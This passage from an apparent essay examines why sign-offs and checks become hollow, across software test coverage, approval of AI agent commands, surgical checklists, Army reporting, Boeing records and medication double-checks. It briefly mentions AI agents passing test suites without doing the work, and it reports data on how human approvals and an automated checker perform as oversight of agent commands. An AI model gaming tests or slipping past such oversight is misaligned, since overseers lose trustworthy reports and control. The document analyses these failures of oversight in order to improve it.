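But a passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it examined, under the conditions in which it ran. Teams often try to measure how much their tests examine by line coverage, the share of lines of code that run during testing. (Review coverage is different: it is the share of changes that someone reviewed.) One definition of done in Kopczyńska's survey required developers to have "satisfied Code Coverage".

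Line coverage is a weak sign of how many faults the tests would catch. Suppose an online shop gives 10% off orders of £100 or more. The program has one line for orders that earn the discount and another for those that don't. Two tests, with orders of £50 and £200, run both lines, so coverage is 100%. If the programmer mistakenly wrote "more than £100", a customer who spends exactly £100 won't get the discount, but both tests will still pass.

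Now suppose someone deletes the part of each test that compares the calculated price with the correct one. The tests still run every line of the shop's program, so coverage stays at 100%, but they pass no matter what price the program calculates and can detect little more than a crash. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the shop meant to exclude gift cards from the discount and the programmer forgot, coverage would still be 100%, because it counts only the lines that exist.

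Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test can't find a fault in a line that never runs. Coverage is therefore useful for finding gaps but makes a poor target. A developer who has to reach 90% can write tests that run the code without checking the results. Mutation testing is a better measure. Developers deliberately add faults to the program, much as Ma and colleagues did, and count how many the tests catch. This can also reveal when an AI agent has satisfied a test suite without delivering the work. Mutation testing takes more computing time, and the result still depends on whether the added faults resemble real ones.

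### Approving what an agent does

Programmers who work with AI agents now give a new kind of sign-off. An agent may ask for permission before running a command, and the user can approve with a single key. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of these requests. As with the approval boards, that figure proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe.

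Anthropic commissioned an experiment that nobody could run in an operating room. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with an AI agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

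Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. We would expect this drop if repeated approval becomes a habit, as it does for pilots who hear the same checklist item several times a day. However, the testers who reached a fiftieth request may have worked faster than the others from the start.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated checker, a separate program that decides whether to block what the agent is about to do. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. These figures imply that the checker missed 116 commands and that testers caught only six of those, about 5%.

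These results favour a decision Anthropic was announcing, to let the checker replace most permission requests. The testers also had less reason to be careful than programmers at work, because the code and the computer were not their own. Still, the dangerous command was visible, and more than six in seven testers approved it. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests tire people into clicking "OK", but he points out that the checker still lets through 11% of dangerous commands.

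Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Another AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

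Many users had already stopped making the check. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. These choices show up in the data, as the Bedford pilots' missing control checks did, but an approval given without reading looks the same as a careful one.

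People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them a larger question. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans. This shows that they don't approve everything an agent proposes, but it doesn't measure how well they check, because they may have been expressing a preference more often than catching a mistake. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

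Removing the small approvals leaves more work for the person who reviews the finished code. Anthropic says business users of the automated checker submit about 25% more code changes than other business users, though this may be because keen users adopted it sooner. At some companies, agents now work through the night and deliver finished changes for engineers to review in the morning. An engineer would need ten hours to review 2,000 lines at 200 lines an hour, the limit McIntosh and colleagues used to identify hasty reviews.

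## Why do organisations collect signatures for checks nobody made?

A pilot may answer "set" out of habit or hurry, without looking at the switch. An organisation has other reasons to keep asking for such answers, filing them and reporting them to others, often for years, when many of the people involved know how little they mean. Those reasons depend on what managers can see, what they ask for, and what happens to someone who admits that a check wasn't made.

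### What the manager sees

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists from eight Canadian provinces by telephone in 2011. Most said that teams went through the surgical checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not.

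A surgeon in Ontario said nurses lean towards marking the list complete because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". The manager wasn't in the operating room and has only the form to go by, so a false tick avoids the awkward question that a blank box would raise. The nurse may also have been able to tick the box but not to make the check happen. Interviewees described surgeons who refused to take part, colleagues who were out of the room, and nurses too intimidated to insist.

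Some hospitals' records were too crude to show which checks had been skipped. A surgeon in British Columbia said that a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. Only a few hospitals sent someone to watch, and many relied on the nurses' own entries for their audits. Auditing those entries can find blank forms but not false ones, so staff who want to avoid trouble learn to leave no blanks, even when the pressure is mild. Several interviewees said that skipping the checklist had no consequences.

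The researchers invited 913 people, so the 51 who took part may have had stronger opinions than most, and we can't tell from the interviews how common false ticks were. David Urbach, one of the researchers, also led the study that found hardly any benefit from Ontario's checklists. False ticks would help explain that result, but staff in the other provinces described much the same thing.

### 297 days of training in 256

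Sometimes people sign falsely because they can't do everything the rules require. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the U.S. Army War College, describe this in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They cite a 2002 study which found that the Army required 297 days of training a year from a company, a unit led by a captain, when only 256 days were available. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all their compulsory training and paperwork in the cycle that prepared them for deployment.

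Most of these requirements are for training, not checks, but officers certify them the same way. Units could rarely report that they had left something out. If the work doesn't fit into the year and every unit reports it done, some reports must be false, however honest the officers are.

Wong and Gerras asked scores of officers how they managed. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once in each person's name, so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit gave its quarterly training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls. One colonel's brigade commander had to submit a report every Friday, so the battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and the companies, writing on Wednesday, described events that had not happened yet.

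These are anecdotes, and Wong and Gerras don't say how many officers admitted to what. Many officers at first denied ever giving a false report, then usually hinted otherwise after about 20 minutes of discussion. Persistent questioning may have led some to exaggerate. But the training-day calculation doesn't depend on their stories.

Officers who can't meet every requirement have to choose which ones to meet properly, and they may choose well. But when they report 100% for every requirement, readers can't tell which ones they chose. Wong and Gerras want the Army to cut its requirements and leaders to accept reports of 85% in some areas, which is close to the highest rate possible under the 2002 figures.

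Lack of time is a weaker explanation in surgery, where the checklist should take only a few minutes. However, nurses in the Canadian interviews did complain that documenting it added to their work.

### Reports for people outside

People who receive false reports may accept them because the reports are still useful. Most of the Pentagon staff officers Wong and Gerras spoke to, who handle the Army's figures, already knew that much of the data was unreliable. One had sent in such figures himself in an earlier post. The reports let the Army answer questions from Congress and the Defense Department on time.

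Sociologists call this separation of paperwork from work "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 paper on why bodies such as schools and hospitals have so many formal procedures. They argued that an organisation needs outsiders to believe it is properly run, because its funding and legal standing may depend on that belief. It therefore adopts the procedures outsiders expect. When these procedures get in the way of the work, staff follow them on paper and do the work differently. Managers avoid inspecting the work closely because that would expose the difference.

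People can do this for good reasons. A captain told Wong and Gerras that he had to make an illustrated slide for headquarters after every incident, even when he had shot a dog. He had already reported each incident by radio and in writing, and he sometimes had four hours before his next mission. He used that time to plan the mission and began pasting together new slides from old ones. He admitted that the slides no longer showed headquarters what was going on. According to a senior officer, some soldiers stopped reporting contact with the enemy to avoid making the slides.

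In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often examine the system meant to control the work, because examining the work itself is slow and expensive. They check whether a procedure exists, whether the forms are complete and who signed them. Organisations respond by producing what is easy to audit. Power called such audits rituals of verification, because they can reassure everyone involved while revealing little about the work. For example, an outside auditor approved the safety system of the Bedford jet's operator without watching a flight.

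Both theories describe a tendency, but neither can predict how wide the gap will be in a particular place. The British hospitals that Pickering and colleagues observed faced similar outside demands, yet some held time-outs far more often than others. Outside pressure may explain why an organisation keeps the form, but something inside the organisation must also affect whether staff do the check.

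### When nothing goes wrong

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, engineers examined the damage and found reasons to accept the risk, and the shuttle returned safely. They came to expect damage that they had first seen as a warning. Then a seal failed after a cold night, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules, and that the group's idea of an acceptable risk had gradually shifted.

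People now use the term more loosely, for any shortcut that becomes normal because nothing bad happens. The Bedford pilots' habit of skipping the full control check fits this looser meaning.

A worker can learn the wrong lesson from accurate experience. Suppose a check would find a dangerous fault once in 1,000 times. Someone who skips it 500 times has a 61% chance of never letting a fault through, and would then reasonably conclude that skipping it is safe. If 20 people at a company do this, they will let through about ten faults between them. The company could learn from these faults that skipping the check is dangerous, even though most of its workers can't, but only if its records show which checks they skipped. If workers mark every check as done, a manager who investigates one of the faults will think that somebody made the check and that it didn't work. The manager may then add another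 check, which leaves staff even less time for the first one.

Signing also gets easier with practice. Army rules require a superior to counsel each officer at the start of the rating period and again every quarter. The officer, the superior and a more senior officer initial a form to confirm the dates of these sessions. According to Wong and Gerras, the quarterly sessions are extremely rare, yet officers submit tens of thousands of these forms every year, and nobody objects to the invented dates unless they fall on a weekend.

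Wong and Gerras describe "ethical fading", in which an officer may feel uneasy about signing the first false form, but after many more no longer sees it as a question of honesty. They add that most officers would hate to tell a superior face to face that they had done training they hadn't, but would find it easier to report the same thing by ticking a box. If they are right, moving sign-off from a conversation to a screen could make false entries more common, but they didn't test this in their interviews.

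### The Boeing 787 test records

In April 2024 Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, that workers in South Carolina might have skipped a required inspection on some of its 787 airliners. The inspection confirms that the wings and body are properly connected electrically where they join, which matters if lightning strikes. *Boeing faces new FAA probe* (Johnson, 2024) quotes an email to staff from Scott Stocker, the head of the 787 programme, in which he wrote that several people had recorded a required test as completed without performing it.

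Boeing found out because a worker noticed something irregular and told a manager. Stocker thanked the worker in his email. An audit of the paperwork would probably have missed the problem, because the test was recorded as done. Boeing's engineers concluded that there was no immediate danger to flights, and no aircraft left service. The FAA opened an investigation into whether employees had falsified records. The agency said that Boeing was reinspecting every 787 still in production and would also need a plan for those already flying (Michigan Public, 2024).

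Stocker's email, as Johnson quotes it, doesn't explain why the workers skipped the test. In *Anonymous Boeing Employee Letter to PSI* (2024), sent to a Senate subcommittee, a former employee alleged that managers had coerced staff into approving work they had not inspected. The letter concerns 787s from South Carolina, but it is one person's allegation and doesn't show what happened with this test.

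More than two years later, the FAA does not appear to have published a conclusion about the test records, though it has acted against Boeing on other matters. The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds at two factories that work on a different aircraft, the 737. Boeing paid in January 2026, according to The Safety Mag's *Boeing paid US$3.1-million FAA fine over widespread safety violations* (2026). In one violation, an employee pressed a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

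In July 2026 the FAA again let Boeing certify all its own new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as fit to fly. For about eight months before that, Boeing and the FAA had issued the certificates in alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) found similar production quality whichever of them was signing. This is reassuring about the final certificate, but it is weaker evidence that individual tests were done, because a false entry in the production records could mislead an FAA inspector as easily as one from Boeing.

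Another set of inspections on the Boeing 787 has since come into question. The FAA said in a February proposal (Federal Register, 2026) that some sealant in the fuel tanks had not been inspected as required during production, and that a defect could lead to an explosion if lightning struck. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, reports that the final order takes effect on 7 December and that Boeing had no documents confirming the inspections. Neither source connects this with the 2024 case. Airlines must now inspect 60 American aircraft, at about 34 hours of work and $2,890 each, excluding any repairs. Because the documents are missing, inspectors at least know where to look, which they would not if the records had been falsified.

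### A form that nobody can leave blank

One remedy for skipped checks is to stop people from continuing until they have completed the list. Vanderbilt University Medical Center did this with its surgical time-out. Patient Safety Solutions' *Vanderbilt's Electronic Procedural Timeout* (2016) summarises a study of the system by Rothman and colleagues. Before the incision, a large screen in the operating room shows 13 questions, or three in an emergency. Staff can't continue documenting the operation until they have ticked every item. Since introducing the system, the hospital has had essentially 100% compliance and no operation on the wrong patient or body part.

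With this system, staff can't forget the time-out or easily fill it in after the operation, and everyone in the room can see the questions. Staff also seem to have accepted it and kept using it. For comparison, Patient Safety Solutions cites a study by Singer and colleagues, who watched more than 200 operations in South Carolina and saw teams complete the whole checklist in 3%.

But the two percentages measure different things. Singer's observers recorded what teams did, whereas Vanderbilt's figure is based on ticks in software that allows no result other than 100%. The rate would be the same whether every team held a careful conversation or a nurse clicked through all 13 questions while the others talked about something else. It therefore shows that the software works, but is very little evidence of whether anyone made the checks. To find that out, someone would have to watch the time-outs,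 as researchers did at the Belgian hospital.

The absence of wrong operations is better evidence in principle, because some could have occurred. However, Patient Safety Solutions concedes that such errors are too rare for their absence to show that the system prevented any. Suppose a hospital performs 30,000 operations a year and one in 100,000 goes wrong in this way. Even if its time-outs achieved nothing, the hospital would have a 74% chance of getting through a year without such an error and a 41% chance of getting through three.

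The Army also makes soldiers complete an online survey about the risks of their journey before they go on leave, partly to stop them from driving when they are short of sleep. An officer told Wong and Gerras that soldiers know which answers are expected and click those.

A form that can't be submitted with blanks can also make records less accurate. On an ordinary form, a nurse who knows the team skipped the introductions can leave that box empty. If the software won't accept a blank, the nurse has to interrupt the surgeon or record something false. Designers could avoid this by adding a "not done" option with a space for the reason. The hospital's completion rate would fall below 100%, but it would learn which items teams skip and why. Sensors like those on the Boeing 777 avoid the problem entirely, but only for items a machine can read.

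### What a mandate is good for

A compulsory check reaches teams that might not adopt it voluntarily, and those teams may need it most. It can also set a minimum, even when people do no more than they must. The Copenhagen teams skipped much of their checklist, but they always covered the patient's identity and the procedure at the time-out. Some of those conversations might not have happened without a requirement.

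A rule also helps junior staff. A nurse who asks a surgeon to stop may seem to be questioning the surgeon's competence, but she can avoid this by saying that the hospital requires the pause. The Canadian interviews suggest that many nurses needed this help, because surgeons often resisted the checklist and some nurses were too shy to speak up. A nurse in Nova Scotia thought people might be more diligent if the checklist were mandatory. Several interviewees wanted regular or random audits by people outside the operating team, with consequences for those who didn't comply.

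Others blamed compulsion. An anaesthetist in British Columbia said management had forced the checklist on staff, hurting morale and causing tension. Many staff had learned about it from a memo or an email, with little training and no time to try it out. Gagliardi and colleagues describe the evidence on penalties as mixed, so the case for strict enforcement is weaker than the case for having a rule.

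The rule helps the nurse only if her manager supports her when she holds up an operation. Surgeons and anaesthetists in the interviews complained that the checklist caused delays. If her manager questions her both when an operation goes ahead without a complete form and when one starts late, the easiest way for her to avoid trouble is to tick the boxes without making the checks.

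## When does a second checker add anything?

A manager who learns that one checker missed a fault may well add a second. In theory, this greatly reduces the number of missed errors. Suppose the first checker misses 10% of errors, or 100 out of every 1,000. If the second checker is equally good, and those 100 errors are no harder for him to catch than any others, he catches 90 of them. Together they miss 10 of the 1,000, or 1%.

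Now suppose he repeats her answer in half of the cases. Of the 100 errors she missed, he repeats her answer on 50 and so misses those too. He examines the other 50 and misses five, so together they miss 55, or 5.5%. If he always repeats her answer, they miss all 100, as many as she would miss alone. In general, if each checker misses a share *m* of errors and the second repeats the first one's answer in a share *c* of cases, the pair misses *m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*). Even if he repeats only one answer in ten, they miss 19 errors, compared with 10 if he never repeats her answer.

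*c* is hard to estimate. THERP, a method engineers use to predict human error, has five levels of dependence between one person's action and the next, from zero to complete. Yang and Park write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values behind these levels did not come from experiments.

Hiding the first checker's answer from the second doesn't guarantee the full benefit of a second check, because both can still miss the same errors. If a pharmacy puts the wrong label on a syringe, two nurses who each read the label will both pass it. The same could happen when a second AI model reviews an agent's work using only the agent's report.

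### Knowing the answer already

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at an Australian children's hospital. The observers noted whether the second nurse checked independently or had first heard something from the first nurse that might influence the check. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

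Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently checked 36 of these (1.0%). They made a primed check of 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none of the other 6.5%. An audit that counted only second signatures could have reported excellent compliance.

The double-checked doses were about as likely to contain an error as the others (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). A modest benefit is still possible, partly because the comparison group had only 231 doses, but the result is far from the tenfold reduction that a good independent checker should achieve. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work any better.

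The second check was optional for another 1,577 doses. Nurses chose to make one for 416 of them, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Patient Safety Solutions reports that independent checks were rare here too, at 1.7%, so independence can't explain the difference. Nurses who ask for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives their colleague something definite to examine, or they may be more careful in general.

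Two nurses can discuss an error without noticing it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could have caught them at the double-check. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

Seeing a colleague's work isn't always harmful, though. In most code review tools, reviewers can read earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether this distracts them. They asked 85 developers to review a code change containing three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help them find the other bug of that type but make them more likely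 to miss the third.

In one version of the task, the comment was about a missing value that could crash the program. Reviewers rarely look for this fault because they expect other parts of the program to prevent it. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second such bug, compared with two of the 17 who did not see it. In the other version, the comment was about an ordinary mistake in the program's logic and made no clear difference.

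Neither comment clearly stopped developers from finding the third bug. In the first version, 14 of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't see it. That difference may be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out that the comment made the bug harder to find. The experiment recorded which bugs developers found, not where they looked, so it is only indirect evidence that the comment drew their attention to something they would have ignored.

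These comments reported a fault, such as a value that might be missing, which gave the reviewer a reason to look for others. In a primed check in a hospital, the second nurse usually hears an answer that the first believes to be right, such as "that's five millilitres, isn't it?", and so has a reason to stop looking.

Even a misleading all-clear from a first checker may do less damage than one would expect. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. In one experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made. For the first three quarters of the images, the marks showed every E. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, who saw no marks. The last quarter of the images contained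 nine Es, none of them marked. The second inspectors found 3.05 of these on average, almost as many as the 3.21 found by people working alone. Each group had only 19 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Relying on the other checker

People often put less effort into a task they share, which psychologists call social loafing. It can weaken a double-check even when neither checker knows what the other found.

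*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each two-hour simulation, two nurses gave medicines with errors planted among them, checking some sets alone and others by independent double-check. Cymek ran a similar comparison in another experiment with the blurred images, in which second inspectors saw no marks. She combined the results of people who believed they were partners, though their computers were not connected.

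The "expected" column below shows what two independent checkers would find together, given how much one person finds alone. It assumes that all checkers are equally good and all errors are equally hard to find.

| | One person alone | Pair, expected | Pair, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
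| Image inspectors | 39.8% | 63.7% | 70.9% |

A second check gave the nurses about half of the expected gain and the image inspectors all of it. Experienced nurses came close to the expected gain, but less experienced nurses did not improve with a second check. Those less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. As first checkers they had no answer to copy, so the most likely explanation is that they took less care because somebody would check after them. Some of the overall shortfall among nurses may come from errors that are hard for everyone to spot.

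Cymek's inspectors didn't loaf, perhaps because they had nothing else to do. *Redundant Automation Monitoring (2018)* reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, as a nurse on a ward might. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked as hard as people on their own, and pairs did better. Two signatures on a form don't provide this feedback because they don't show what each person found.

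The other checker may also be a machine. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simple flight simulation. An automated aid signalled when to respond to the gauges and map, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

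Skitka's fuller report, *Automation*, gives an average of 1.85 missed events and 3.25 wrong instructions followed, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If a person working alone misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two people who miss events independently of each other should both miss only about 0.6. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size. But the test was hard for the pairs, because the second student also had to work through multiplication problems and only the first could press the buttons. NASA's parallel study with real pilots found the same kinds of error in two-person crews, but it did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

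Skitka and her colleagues also tried to make people check. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the mistakes people make with automated aids did reduce it. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those told only that they could verify them. The explanation did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

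Relying on another checker is often sensible. In another experiment in Skitka's report, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students who had never had one. But they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. Cymek describes a document-checking study that found a similar pattern between people. Those who checked after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but those who checked after a poor one did not. People are most tempted to rely on a first checker who is good, so they are least likely to look for the few errors that remain.

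### Keeping quiet

Sometimes the second checker sees an error and doesn't mention it. In the opening example, the second checker independently found 90 of the 100 errors his colleague had missed. If he mentions only 60 of them, 40 get through, and the pair misses 4% instead of 1%. Telling him to look harder would not help with the 30 he saw but didn't mention.

Researchers have less direct evidence for this failure, because observers can't tell a checker who keeps quiet from one who noticed nothing. That makes it hard to say why the first officers Berman watched corrected a smaller share of deviations than the captains did. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) lists deference to authority among the causes of failed medicine checks. Deference may also keep a checker from noticing an error at all, if a junior nurse assumes that a senior colleague's calculation is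 right and barely looks at it.

If both checkers write down their answers before comparing them, a junior nurse can point to two different figures instead of accusing anybody of a mistake. She still needs the authority to hold the medicine back until they have settled the difference.

### What the second look costs

In the Australian hospital, each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. If those checks had also taken 6.4 minutes, preventing one error would have taken about 124 hours. That might be worthwhile for a chemotherapy dose that could kill a child, but is hard to justify for a vitamin tablet.

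In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise over 40 months and 4,417 patients, though that may be too few patients to reveal a change in the rarest and worst mistakes. The lower error rate with optional checks also supports her argument.

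However, nurses can only ask for help with errors they suspect. In the trial, experienced nurses found fewer errors than junior nurses when working alone and gained the most from a second check, so the people who would benefit most may be the least likely to ask.

*Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, published by the safety organisation ECRI, defends the practice. It cites a 2001 study in which independent checks found 95% of errors planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders. The study shows that a second checker can be very good at finding errors, but not how many of them a first checker would have missed. The paper advises using such checks selectively, which is closer to Westbrook's position than to a rule covering two thirds of all doses.

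Nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards. A hospital could reserve them for the few medicines where a mistake would be disastrous. The second nurse would have the original prescription and the vial, not just the filled syringe and her colleague's figures. She would work out the dose before hearing her colleague's answer, and could stop the injection if their answers differed. Where a ward can't spare the time for this, a single nurse who knows that nobody will check after her may be just as safe as two who confirm each other's answer.

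## Which organisational conditions kept checks substantive?

Observers in some hospitals have seen teams make many more checks than before, and airlines have found ways to learn about checks that their crews skip. Almost all of these hospitals and airlines changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes worked. Because recorded compliance can rise without any change in what staff do, the most useful evidence comes from researchers who watched people at work or measured patient outcomes.

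### Explaining why and showing how

Conley, Singer and colleagues interviewed surgeons and the people introducing the surgical checklist at five hospitals in Washington State in late 2009 (*Effective surgical safety checklist implementation*, 2011). Where leaders explained why the hospital wanted the checklist and taught staff at length how to use it, staff supported it and used it thoroughly. Where leaders did not, staff saw no reason for the checklist and were poorly prepared to use it. They became frustrated, lost interest and eventually abandoned it, even though it was compulsory throughout the hospital.

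Explaining the reason for a check may help because people then know what a wrong answer would look like. A nurse who knows why the antibiotic must be given within the last 60 minutes has a reason to question the answer "given", which a nurse who only received the form by email may lack.

The researchers studied only five hospitals and relied on interviews, some with the people whose work they were assessing. Leaders may also find it easier to explain a checklist to staff who already like the idea.

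Later research has added little detail. Gillespie and Marshall, in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (2015), reviewed 35 studies. Sixteen mentioned teaching sessions but gave little or no information about their number or content. Some hospitals required nurses, but not doctors, to attend. Many doctors thought the checklist redundant because they believed they already did the checks on it. Gillespie and Marshall concluded that teams are more likely to keep using a checklist if doctors lead its introduction and clinicians adapt it to their own work. But no study followed up for more than a year, which is a short time in which to see whether a habit lasts.

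### Volunteers in South Carolina

By March 2011, all 65 South Carolina hospitals that performed surgery had agreed to introduce the checklist through a voluntary twelve-step programme. Hospitals adapted the checklist to local needs, tried it on a small scale, watched teams use it and coached them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Each hospital also formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives, according to *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues.

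Nearly every hospital took part in some of the programme, but only 14 had completed it by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares them with 44 others. At the 14 hospitals, the share of inpatients who died within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the others it went from 3.50% to 3.71%, a rise that may be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between the hospitals, the two trends differed by 22%.

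Comparing the two groups gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a statewide improvement in surgery should have helped both. The groups also had similar trends before the programme began, so the 14 hospitals were not already improving faster.

However, the hospitals sorted themselves into the two groups. A hospital that can complete twelve steps probably has managers who care about safety and staff with time to spare, and either could reduce deaths in other ways. For *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, Singer, Berry and colleagues surveyed the people leading the work at 32 hospitals in North and South Carolina. Only 24% said their hospital could easily find time for staff to work on improving the operating rooms. The clearest difference between the hospitals that reported the best results and the rest was how involved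 senior managers were. The programme's designers, including two leaders of the WHO pilot, helped evaluate it.

The fall in deaths does not show that teams carried out every check. In staff surveys after the programme, only 55% of physicians and 58% of other staff said their whole team always stopped at all three points. Observers watched 207 operations in ten hospitals. Teams completed all 12 items on the observers' form in 13% of the operations, and at least 80% of the items in 47%. PSNet summarises a later paper on these operations in *Relationship Between Operating Room Teamwork, Contextual Factors, and Safety Checklist Performance*. This is the South Carolina study that Patient Safety Solutions compared with Vanderbilt's system. Its figure of 3% is lower, apparently because it used a stricter count.

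Teams did more of the checklist when the surgeon seemed committed to it. In the later paper, this held for items that require a conversation, such as the surgeon's plan for the operation, but not for procedural checks such as the antibiotic. That makes sense, because a nurse and an anaesthetist can confirm a drug without the surgeon, but only the surgeon can give the surgeon's view of the case.

The same observer rated both the surgeon's commitment and the checklist, so a well-run checklist may have made the surgeon look more committed. The observers also worked at the hospitals they were assessing. They rated teamwork as excellent in 74% of operations, and Singer and colleagues suspect that some observers missed poor behaviour or were reluctant to report it.

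Two academic hospitals later redesigned and relaunched their checklist. According to PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*, teams then covered more of the items and followed them more faithfully. This suggests that a hospital can restore proper use of a checklist after it has lapsed, but because the redesign and relaunch happened together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

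### Training the whole team

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, trained its operating-room staff to work as teams. The training borrowed from crew resource management, which teaches airline crews to communicate and to challenge one another. Staff learned to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, guided by a checklist. Coaches spoke to each hospital's team every quarter for a year.

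The department trained its hospitals in stages, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2010) compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 untrained ones. Cardiovascular Business gives the sample as 182,409 procedures. The annual death rate fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others, according to PSNet.

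The difference in starting rates makes this less impressive. Deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 procedures in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others, so both groups finished at the same rate. Paddock, who reported on the study for Medical News Today, notes that the hospitals most in need may have received the training first. Hospitals with unusually high death rates tend to improve even without help, because their high rates are partly due to chance.

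Training could plausibly make checks more substantive by making it easier for junior staff to say that something is wrong. But the researchers counted deaths, so their result can't show whether people checked more carefully, spoke up more often or planned operations better. Hayes writes in *Surgical Safety Checklist* that accident rates fell in most parts of aviation after crews began this training, but that no controlled study shows the training was responsible.

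### Giving each profession a part to lead

At many hospitals a nurse leads the whole checklist and has to interrupt surgeons and anaesthetists to do it. One hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, which had taken part in the WHO pilot, left the checklist entirely to nurses. A neighbouring hospital had introduced the checklist independently and shared the lead among anaesthetists, surgeons and nurses.

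Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at each of two hospitals. Teams at the pilot hospital held a time-out in 99% of operations, against 48% at the other hospital, and a sign-in in 96%, against 31%. But when teams at the other hospital did hold a sign-in or time-out, at least two of the three professions were more likely to take part than at the pilot hospital. A manager looking only at how often teams held the checks would have rated the pilot hospital higher and missed its lower participation.

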